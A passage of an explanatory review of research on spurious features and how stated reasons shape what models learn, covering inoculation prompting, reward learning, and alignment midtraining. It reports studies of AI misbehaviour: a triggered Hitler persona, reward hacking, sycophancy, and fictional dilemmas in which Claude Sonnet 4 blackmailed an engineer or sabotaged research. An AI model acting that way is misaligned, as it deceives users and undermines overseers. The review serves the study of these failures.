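If the behaviour depends on the instruction, similar prompts should bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format. The model said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this prompt at test time, seven of the ten said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. With it,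 the nine models in which inoculation had worked almost always said "Hitler". Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back, though results varied widely between models. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers for the persona.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced this problem but did not remove it. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, the original inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time after such training, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a version of inoculation that adds clean examples to the training data. In all 36 comparisons using prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, the trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation.

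According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives only partial protection against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

#### Losing a wrong rule without gaining the right one

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) describes a more basic failure. Its models learned from arithmetic problems to agree with users' answers, but were meant to correct users who were wrong. When the inoculation prompt came after the user's message, agreement with wrong answers fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points. But the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's result.

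Naming a spurious feature doesn't identify the relevant one. Discouraging agreement, for example, rules out one response but leaves several others, most of them useless. The relevant feature was easier to find in the sentiment experiment because Llama could already judge whether a review was positive.

### Finding a cue that nobody has named

A designer can mark a grey patch or write an instruction about ambiance only after noticing that the model might use that feature. Wichers and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of inoculation prompting. One response is to train the model first and then use explanation tools to see what it relies on.

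Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of tool in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction, another measures sensitivity to a concept the user names, and the last ranks training examples by their influence. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed this by adding the cue to other images, which changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

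Highlighting pixels and testing concepts could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but worked less well for the blur. No tool reliably exposed a cue that the user didn't know about. Someone unaware of the tag might inspect only images without it, and would have no reason to test it as a concept. Highlighting also wrongly flagged models that did not use the cue.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. None of the tools helped participants who had not heard about possible spurious cues to identify the faulty models. Only the concept test helped those who had, and only when the cues were visible.

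Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a method that doesn't require an expert to identify the misleading cue in advance. They train a network, mark the inputs it is most sensitive to as irrelevant, train another network, and repeat. On the 25-pixel images, the first two networks found the two rules, and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy. The method produces a set of models that all fit the training data, so an expert still has to decide which one uses the right feature.

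#### Writing possible shortcuts as code

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate more of the search for text classifiers. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for instance by checking a sentence for a negation.
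2. The program runs this code on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, another language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's predictions shift away from the associated label, the classifier relies on the pattern.
4. The same code sorts the training examples into groups with and without the pattern, which researchers can balance for retraining.

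For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the search found ten patterns, including shared words and negation. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, another classifier, relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern in which one sentence contains a word like "always" and the other a word like "never", although this pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. A pattern's strong correlation with a label is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the pattern.

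Retraining raised BERT's accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points, to 65.0%, on a test where shared words are misleading. On toxic comment detection, its accuracy for the group where it did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers reached using groups labelled by hand.

*UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses cues such as topic or style. It also needs examples where a pattern appears without its usual label, which perfectly confounded data don't contain. It uses these examples to check whether a classifier overuses the pattern, and then to balance the groups.

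#### Looking for the cue in the weights

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) do without exceptions by examining how fine-tuning changes a language model's weights. They assume that a spurious factor, such as a malicious persona behind every example of insecure code, is improbable under the pretrained model and pushes the weights in the same direction each time. The task itself is more varied, so its effects spread over many directions. Under these assumptions, they prove that the strongest single direction in the weight change approximates the spurious factor. They then discard the fine-tuned model and repeat the fine-tuning, removing the part of each update that lies in that direction.

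On insecure code, this method eliminated the misaligned answers while keeping 98% of the performance gained on the task. On bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The method requires no labels for the cue, but the cue must be more surprising than the task. If the relevant attribute were more surprising, the method could remove that instead, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the field should inspect the direction before blocking it.

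## Learning a reward from people who name the relevant feature

In the agent experiments described so far, a designer wrote the reward function. Many systems instead learn it from people, who demonstrate a task or compare pairs of attempts at it. A training algorithm then optimises a policy for the learned reward. If features are confounded in the demonstrations or comparisons, the learned reward may be wrong, and then even a policy that maximises it perfectly will do the wrong thing.

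With comparisons, researchers usually assume that the probability of a person's choice depends on the total rewards r(A) and r(B) of the two attempts:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Training adjusts r to make people's choices as probable as possible. If r(A) is 2 higher than r(B), the model gives A a 0.88 probability of being chosen.

### High accuracy and poor behaviour

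*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes causal variables, which influence the true reward, from nuisance variables, which do not but may correlate with it. Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons, but a policy optimised for it performs poorly by the true reward. The learned reward may rely on nuisance variables, or it may combine causal variables in a way that works only on the training data. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the correct reward is present throughout training.

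The researchers tested this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. A program used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task. The reward model's inputs contained all the information it needed.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
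| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the poor policy an average of 45.0 and the good one only 3.4, so the problem was the reward rather than policy training.

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. Suppose this reward subtracts 10 points for each metre from the target and adds 0.01 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the comparisons never exceed 10, speed contributes at most 0.1 points, which changes few predictions. But an arm spinning at 1,000 gains 10 points, enough to make up for being a metre from the target. Optimisation takes the policy into situations that the comparisons did not cover, so the learned reward's accuracy on similar comparisons is a poor guide to how the policy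 will behave.

Removing the nuisance variables from the model's inputs greatly improved reaching, but it did not help with feeding. The learned reward for feeding used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The two measures agreed in most of the training data because the spoon nearly always approached from the front. Someone who named the spoon's position relative to the mouth as the relevant feature would have been right, but the model could still have learned the wrong rule from it.

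Better comparisons can help without any explanation. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops, so calm water can look like the goal. Their method asks people to rank the recorded attempts that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In a version with lava to avoid, the method raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65, mainly because fewer training runs learned the spurious goal. The researchers ran each method only five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method also needs recorded attempts that distinguish the two goals, such as one in which the agent stops away from the intended goal.

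### What people leave unmentioned

People can help a learner identify the relevant features by explaining their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two objects and say which features mattered. The learner infers that the features they didn't mention did not matter. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two objects while keeping the person's choice the same.

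Suppose someone prefers a green, tall, heavy mushroom to a red, short, light one, and says that the colour mattered. The learner now has four comparisons:

| Comparison | Preferred mushroom | Other mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Original | green, tall, heavy | red, short, light |
| With heights swapped | green, short, heavy | red, tall, light |
| With weights swapped | green, tall, light | red, short, heavy |
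| With both swapped | green, short, light | red, tall, heavy |

Suppose a mushroom's reward is the sum of the coefficients for whichever of green, tall and heavy apply to it, and all three coefficients start at zero. Training on the original comparison raises them equally. If each reaches 1, the model gives a red, tall, heavy mushroom a reward of 2 and a green, short, light one a reward of 1, so it chooses the wrong mushroom. Across all four comparisons, the preferred mushroom is taller twice and shorter twice, so the changes to the height coefficient cancel out. The changes to the weight coefficient cancel out in the same way, and only the coefficient for green grows.

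If k unmentioned features differ between the objects, the method can add 2^k − 1 comparisons. Naming one of six features can therefore produce up to 31 new comparisons, each of which separates the named feature from at least one other.

Peng and colleagues also asked people which object they preferred on each feature, and gave these answers the same weight in training as the overall choices. In simulations with six features, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone, and its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better on a flight-booking task, in which people wrote descriptions in their own words and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

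A study with 36 people found similar results with mushrooms. The participants applied scoring rules the researchers gave them, so the study did not test how well people can explain their own tastes. Twelve people only chose between mushrooms, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve did both and described what mattered. The second group took longer than the first and found it harder to describe their preferences. The third group had the most to do but showed no significant increase in time or difficulty. Because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence that descriptions require no extra effort.

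A person may also leave out weight because it makes no difference between these two mushrooms, even though it would matter for a much heavier one. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the values the two objects have, instead of trying every possible value. This does not help if the person cared about weight but forgot to mention it. Some of the new comparisons may then have the wrong answer, and the learner will underestimate the importance of weight.

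### From an instruction to a mask

Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way as comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, typically by assuming that a person chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to e^(total reward). *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction. In its task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state: twelve for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

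Suppose a user guides the arm in a wide curve around the laptop, which also brings the arm closer to the person, and says "Stay away".

1. A language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The demonstration keeps further from the laptop than the shortest path does, so GPT-5 completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".
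2. GPT-4o receives the completed instruction and a description of the 19 variables. It returns a mask m, which should have a 1 for the three coordinates of the hand and the three of the laptop, and a 0 for the other 13 variables.
3. A network learns a reward r from the demonstrations, with a penalty for sensitivity to the variables marked 0.
4. The robot chooses the trajectory with the highest total reward. The network also receives the instruction as an input, so it can learn many people's preferences.

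For a state s, let s^(j) be the same state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to variable j. Summed over the states in the demonstrations, the loss is:

L = L_IRL + λ × Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

The penalty has the same purpose as the gradient penalty described earlier, but it uses random changes to the input instead of a derivative.

In the example, a reward for distance from the laptop and a reward for closeness to the person might explain the curve equally well. Changing the person's coordinates does not affect the laptop reward. If it changes the other reward by 0.2 on average, and λ is 10 as in the simulations, the penalty adds 2 to the loss for each of those coordinates in each state. Training therefore favours the laptop reward.

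In simulation, a network that received the instruction only as an input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as this method to do equally well at choosing the better of two trajectories. A test on a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, measured regret, the difference in true reward between the chosen trajectory and the best one available. The method's average regret was 59.4% lower than the comparison network's when the masks were correct, and 44.8% lower when the language model produced them.

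#### When the mask is wrong

If a mask mistakenly has a 1 for an irrelevant variable, no penalty applies and the reward may still rely on that variable, as in ordinary IRL. The opposite mistake, a 0 for a relevant variable, discourages the network from using something the person cares about.

In a test where each preference concerned one object, the masks included every relevant variable when the instructions were clear, but 21% of the variables they marked as relevant were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", that share rose to 47%, and the masks missed 9% of the relevant variables. Having GPT-5 complete the instructions first reduced the share of irrelevant variables to about 30%, but the masks missed about 12% of the relevant ones. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. If it names the table instead of the laptop, an accurate mask for that instruction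 will hide the laptop's position.

The damage also depends on how strictly the learner applies the mask. Setting the masked variables to zero removes them completely, so no number of demonstrations can correct a mistake in the mask. With a penalty, strong evidence from demonstrations can outweigh the mask. With masks from the language model, setting variables to zero performed poorly, especially with many demonstrations, while the penalty continued to help.

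A mask also cannot add a feature or make an existing one more general. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a language model add, generalize, and remove features. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add the distance to the laptop, extend this to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant bowl. In one simulated task that required both adding and removing features, this method scored 1.00, the maximum, while a method that only removed features from a long initial list scored 0.43. The 12 participants in a user study also rated the full method significantly better at understanding their intent. But it relies on the language model's common sense, which fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

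### A robot that names what it is unsure about

People often don't know which feature a robot has misunderstood. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

Suppose that someone demonstrating how to carry a mug always keeps it upright but passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they were concentrating on the mug. The researchers describe the probability of a trajectory as:

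P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i × θ_i × φ_i)

Here φ_i is the trajectory's value for feature i, θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the probability. The demonstrations therefore look the same whichever of the two is zero, and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot show whether the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

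The robot compares each feature's variance across the demonstrations with its variance in simulated trajectories, some of which optimise the feature and some of which ignore it. If the feature varies as much in the demonstrations as in the trajectories that ignore it, the robot says it is uncertain about that feature and asks the person to focus on it. When learning the reward, the robot assumes a high β for this feature and a low β for the others in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones.

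Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both electronics and people. The original demonstrations had neglected the distance to people in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. For each task, participants gave three new demonstrations after each of three types of request. The table shows the average change in the true reward of the trajectories the robot chose, on a scale where 1 is the full range of available rewards.

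| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| The robot asked for demonstrations without further information | −0.018 |
| The robot first showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |
| The robot named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but the improvement was only about 2% of the available range. It also depended on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all features equally, the change after naming the feature was −0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from knowing what the new demonstrations were about, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations were more useful. Merker and colleagues point out that this weighting is justified only if the robot has named the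 feature. After watching the robot's own attempt, participants often misidentified the neglected feature.

Naming a feature also left open what the robot should do about it. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as possible. Participants did not find the task significantly less demanding when the robot named the feature. Five preferred that the robot name the feature, five preferred to see its attempt, and two preferred no information.

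The robot in this study always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. If the robot named the wrong feature, people would presumably demonstrate that one carefully, and the weighting would make the robot learn little from the new demonstrations about the feature it had missed.

People can also separate features by moving objects. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets a person move objects instead. If a cup stands next to the laptop, guiding the arm away from one also guides it away from the other, and none of the models tested learned from such guidance that only the laptop mattered. From corrections that moved only the laptop, one model learned a reward close to the correct one. As with the magic wand in the odd-one-out task, the intervention breaks the confound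 without a verbal explanation. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so it is not yet clear whether other people would make such useful ones.

### How directly the statement constrains the learner

In explanation prediction, a statement about a feature affects an agent's choices only through the representation that its language and policy heads share. The methods for learning rewards apply the statement more directly:

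| Method | What people supply | What the statement changes | Likely effect of naming the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation prediction | A sentence about each object or choice, which a program supplied in the experiments | The shared representation | In confounded training, the policy uses the wrong feature |
| Peng and colleagues | Comparisons and the features that mattered | The set of comparisons | Some added comparisons have wrong answers |
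| Hwang and colleagues | Demonstrations and instructions | The reward's sensitivity to each variable | Training discourages use of the right feature |
| Merker and colleagues | New demonstrations of the feature named by the robot | The weight of each demonstration | The robot still lacks information about the right feature |

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, by a separate group (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), compared an indirect use of reasons with a more direct one. In each attempt, a simulated robot arm handled one of two cubes, and the preferred attempt was always the one with the larger cube. The larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to push it. A program generated the reason given with every comparison, "the cube is larger".

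A language model turned the reason into a vector ψ, and a network turned each attempt into a vector φ. In the indirect version, an extra loss trained the product φ·ψ to predict the preference, but the reward could still use everything else in φ. The direct version split φ into a part parallel to ψ and a remainder:

φ_parallel = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ

φ_remainder = φ − φ_parallel

The researchers trained the model to account for the preference through the reward from the parallel part, and penalised it if the reward from the remainder differed between the two attempts. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the right preference from images after the researchers swapped the colours.

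| Training on two tasks | Picking up | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Reason as an extra loss | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| Reward constrained by the reason | 70.7% | 98.7% |

The extra loss was more effective with four tasks, raising accuracy on picking up from 53.3% to 80.7%, compared with 96.0% for the direct version. The extra loss differs from predicting a sentence, so these results do not measure how well explanation prediction would have worked.

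The reason may also have helped in a way its wording doesn't suggest. The image network had to learn what ψ stood for. In the picking task alone, it could have made φ·ψ large for red cubes and still fitted every preference. Across both tasks, colour fits only if the network uses opposite rules for picking up and pushing, whereas size fits both with the same rule. On this reading, the network could learn from the shared reason that the tasks have a common criterion, and from the reversed colours that the criterion is size. Training with reasons on a single task would test this.

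People would not have to explain every choice. In a version that used the cubes' recorded size, colour and position instead of images, the direct method predicted 82.0% of the picking preferences correctly when every comparison came with a reason, and 78.3% when only a quarter did.

A wrong statement can do more damage in a learned reward than in a single agent, because every policy trained on that reward inherits the mistake. Optimisation can also magnify a small error, as it did with the spinning arm. Running a deconfounded test of the reward or watching a policy trained on it can reveal the mistake.

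## Stated reasons against conflicting examples

When features are perfectly confounded, no training example can contradict a statement about which one matters. In most real training data the confounding is imperfect, so two candidate rules may agree on nearly all the examples and differ on a few. The examples on which they agree are ambiguous. If a designer's stated reason for the right choice supports one rule, an example that favours the other is a conflicting example.

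### What a few displaced coins do

The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin lay at the right end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it in the test, and larger shares reduced this further. They recorded deaths and stuck agents separately.

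Under this mixture, an agent that ignores the coin loses reward in at most one level out of 50. That was enough to overcome most of its preference for running right, without any explanation. But the share of conflicting examples needed depends on the task. In a simple maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training kept producing agents that headed for the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

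### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret training, an adversarial method that makes rare levels of this kind common. Ideally, it minimizes a policy's regret (shortfall from the best possible return) on the worst mixture of levels an adversary can choose. Because the policy can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the ideal therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, including levels it meets only after training. A policy that always goes to the corner cannot meet this standard, because its regret can be as high as 1 when the cheese is elsewhere.

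Real adversaries have to find the levels first, and the researchers tested two methods for doing this. One stores the sampled levels on which the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on those. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. The researchers combined each method with two ways of measuring regret: an exact calculation of the best possible return, and an estimate based on the best return the agent had achieved on that level.

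| Task | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, usually in the corner | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Reach the cheese, usually on a dish | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

In the corner task, every version of minimax regret training worked when separating levels made up 1% of all levels. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

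The regret estimate caused the clearest failure. In the third task, training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, while the separating levels had ten keys and three chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate of its regret was too low. ACCEL therefore selected too few of the separating levels and did worse than ordinary training. In further tests where edits could create separating levels, ACCEL avoided the error even when the original pool had none.

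### A charter against the lowest price

The separating levels in these experiments only had to overcome a feature bias. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested examples that contradict a rule the model has already read about. In alignment midtraining, developers continue a language model's original training using documents that describe how an AI should behave, before they train the model to act as an assistant. They hope the documents will determine which of several possible motives the model learns from later examples.

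The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow either of two rules:

- Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three voyages this week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages this year. Further criteria, such as days since the last voyage, settle ties.
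- Under the profit rule, the voyage goes to the crew with the lowest total quote.

The charter doesn't mention price, so the researchers could make the rules agree or disagree by changing the quotes. In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 has five candidate crews. Only Kest has enough skill, and Kest's quote of 405 coins is also the lowest, with Uvara next at 510. Both rules therefore select Kest. If Kest's quote rose above 510, the charter would still select Kest, but the profit rule would select Uvara.

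The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. One copy was trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of memos, blog posts and similar documents about clerks who follow the charter. Another was trained on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy was trained only on unrelated text. After general training as an assistant, each copy was trained on 8,192 assignments, with answers that were single lines such as "Assignment: R328=Kest" and gave no reason.

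The test used voyages for which the rules led to different crews. In each cell of the table, the first figure is how often the model chose the charter's crew, and the second is how often it chose the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour the charter | 2% of examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
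| Charter | 90% / 7% | 92% / 5% | 13% / 82% |
| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% | 5% / 92% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 38% / 46% | 0% / 62% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined whether the model mostly made charter choices or profit choices, much as explanations determined which attribute the agent used in the confounded odd-one-out task. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with conflicting ones cut charter choices from 90% to 13% in the model trained on documents about the charter, and profit choices from 92% to 46% in the model trained on documents about profit. Each conflicting example was at most 1,200 tokens long, so together they totaled fewer than 200,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the length of the documents.

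#### How much of the documents' influence survived

Baines and colleagues describe both preferences as reversed. This is correct for the charter model, but the model that had read about profit still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew. With 2% of examples favouring the charter, it chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with only 9% for the control model.

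In the testimony calculation, an explanation multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else the learner has observed. The profit documents had roughly this effect, multiplying the odds of choosing the cheapest crew over the charter's crew by about 12 with ambiguous examples and about 10 with conflicting ones. The charter documents, however, multiplied the odds in favour of the charter by about 19 with ambiguous examples but only about 3 with conflicting ones. The profit result is the only case where the researchers found significant resistance to conflicting examples. In Google's Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the documents made little difference once 2% of the examples conflicted with them.

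When 2% of examples favoured profit, increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to 1 billion raised the share of charter choices only from 13% to 17%. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time after ambiguous examples, regardless of which documents it was trained on.

A learner that looks for the rule that best fits its examples should switch from the charter to choosing the cheapest crew, because that rule fits all 8,192 examples and the charter fits only 8,028. A designer would want this switch if the 164 conflicting examples are correct and the documents are out of date. The switch is a failure if those examples are mistakes, which can easily occur in a large dataset.

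In another mixture, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, so each rule fitted 90% of the examples. A stated reason could in principle break this tie, but the mixture removed most of the documents' influence in both directions. This result is more worrying for midtraining than the reversal, because switching from the documents' rule to the other one would not have fitted the examples any better.

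The conflicting examples also made the charter model sensitive to price. After training on ambiguous examples, it kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised that crew's price relative to the cheapest. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, it chose the charter's crew far less often as the price difference grew, so it had not simply exchanged one fixed rule for the other.

#### Rules that no example demonstrated

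A stated rule is most useful where examples are missing. Seven clauses of the charter can decide between crews. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the charter, but only five of these clauses affected the answer in any example. The other two, the weekly limit and the tie-break by deferrals, appeared only in the documents.

All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. When the answer depended on one of the two clauses that were not demonstrated, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The documents clearly helped, but GLM-4.5-Air still got only about half of these cases right, which is too few to say that it follows the clauses.

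About half of the documents worked through specific cases, so the models had read demonstrations even of the two missing clauses. When the researchers replaced those demonstrations with descriptions of the same length, the benefit of midtraining shrank in both models. In a test with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, they removed the worked cases for every clause and followed the documents with ambiguous examples. Charter choices were 22% without the documents, 65% with the usual documents and 37% with descriptions alone. Removing worked cases from the profit documents made almost no difference (81% of choices with them and 79% without). One likely reason is that worked cases help to teach the charter's multi-step procedure, whereas "choose the cheapest" needs no illustration.

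Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness in documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language. Later training examples demonstrated four of its unusual rules and omitted four others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% in test problems that called for them, but its use of the omitted rules fell from 75% to 50%. The examples did not contradict the omitted rules, but training on examples that never used them was apparently enough to make the model use them less.

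#### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

The researchers also replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed assignments and received a reward for correct ones. They used a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and added the weight changes from midtraining to the finished assistant. The voyages were again ambiguous.

With supervised examples, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34 percentage points over the control, although the paper's full results table implies a gap of only 20. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing moderately preferred the charter before reinforcement learning, and this preference decreased slightly during training. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting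 the documents, and then chose the cheapest anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

A larger experiment suggests that other kinds of later training can also weaken the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models similar in size to its o4-mini that were trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other, with reasons given for their choices. The models then learned to reason about mathematics and code. They still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In realistic conversations they mostly behaved similarly whichever set they had been trained on, and in tests with agents their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither.

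#### Knowing the charter without following it

Two of the GLM models were first trained on text about the charter. One was then trained only on ambiguous examples, and the other on examples of which 2% favoured profit. In conversation, they described the charter's clauses about equally well, recited them about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew, and expressed a similar preference for rules over profit. But the first model followed the charter in 90% of the test assignments, and the second in 13%. As with the language head of the odd-one-out agents, a correct statement of the rule is poor evidence that the system uses it.

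This gap did not narrow significantly when the researchers told the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models to follow the charter, mentioning it only by name. Listing the charter's rules in the prompt did help. Adding a phrase such as "sign-off complete under the Charter" to the training answers had no strong effect, at least in the smaller model they tested. Such a phrase names the rule but doesn't explain how it leads to the chosen crew.

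Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap in a different setting. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model expressed this view in conversation and defended it in debates. Reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests then taught the model to cheat. The documents were meant to stop this cheating from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour, but models trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that were not, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against 0.25 to 0.36. An inoculation prompt with a similar message did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

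Documents worked in another experiment, where they linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one. This fits the shipping experiment, where the world was fictional and the documents worked well until examples contradicted them.

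### Responses that include ethical reasoning

Anthropic's research on its Claude models gives a more favourable picture of stated reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something seriously wrong to reach a goal. They tested models on fictional dilemmas that offered a chance to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

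They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these responses lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated responses with an additional instruction, for example to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instruction before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the model's values and the ethics of the situation, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

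The most efficient training data, the "difficult advice" dataset, looked quite different from the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for help. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The response discusses what went wrong in an earlier automated shutdown, suggests a tiered system and leaves the choice of threshold to the architect.

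| Training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Demonstrations of good behaviour (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Responses with more ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

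### Whether reasons or better responses did the work

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are often insufficient and that a model should learn why one action is better than another. Their comparisons support this interpretation but do not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of other changes. The additional instruction also encouraged honesty, deference to people and open objection to unfair rules, so the responses may have recommended better actions as well as justifying them better. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the results were similar when the researchers reduced several of the datasets to 8,000 responses each.

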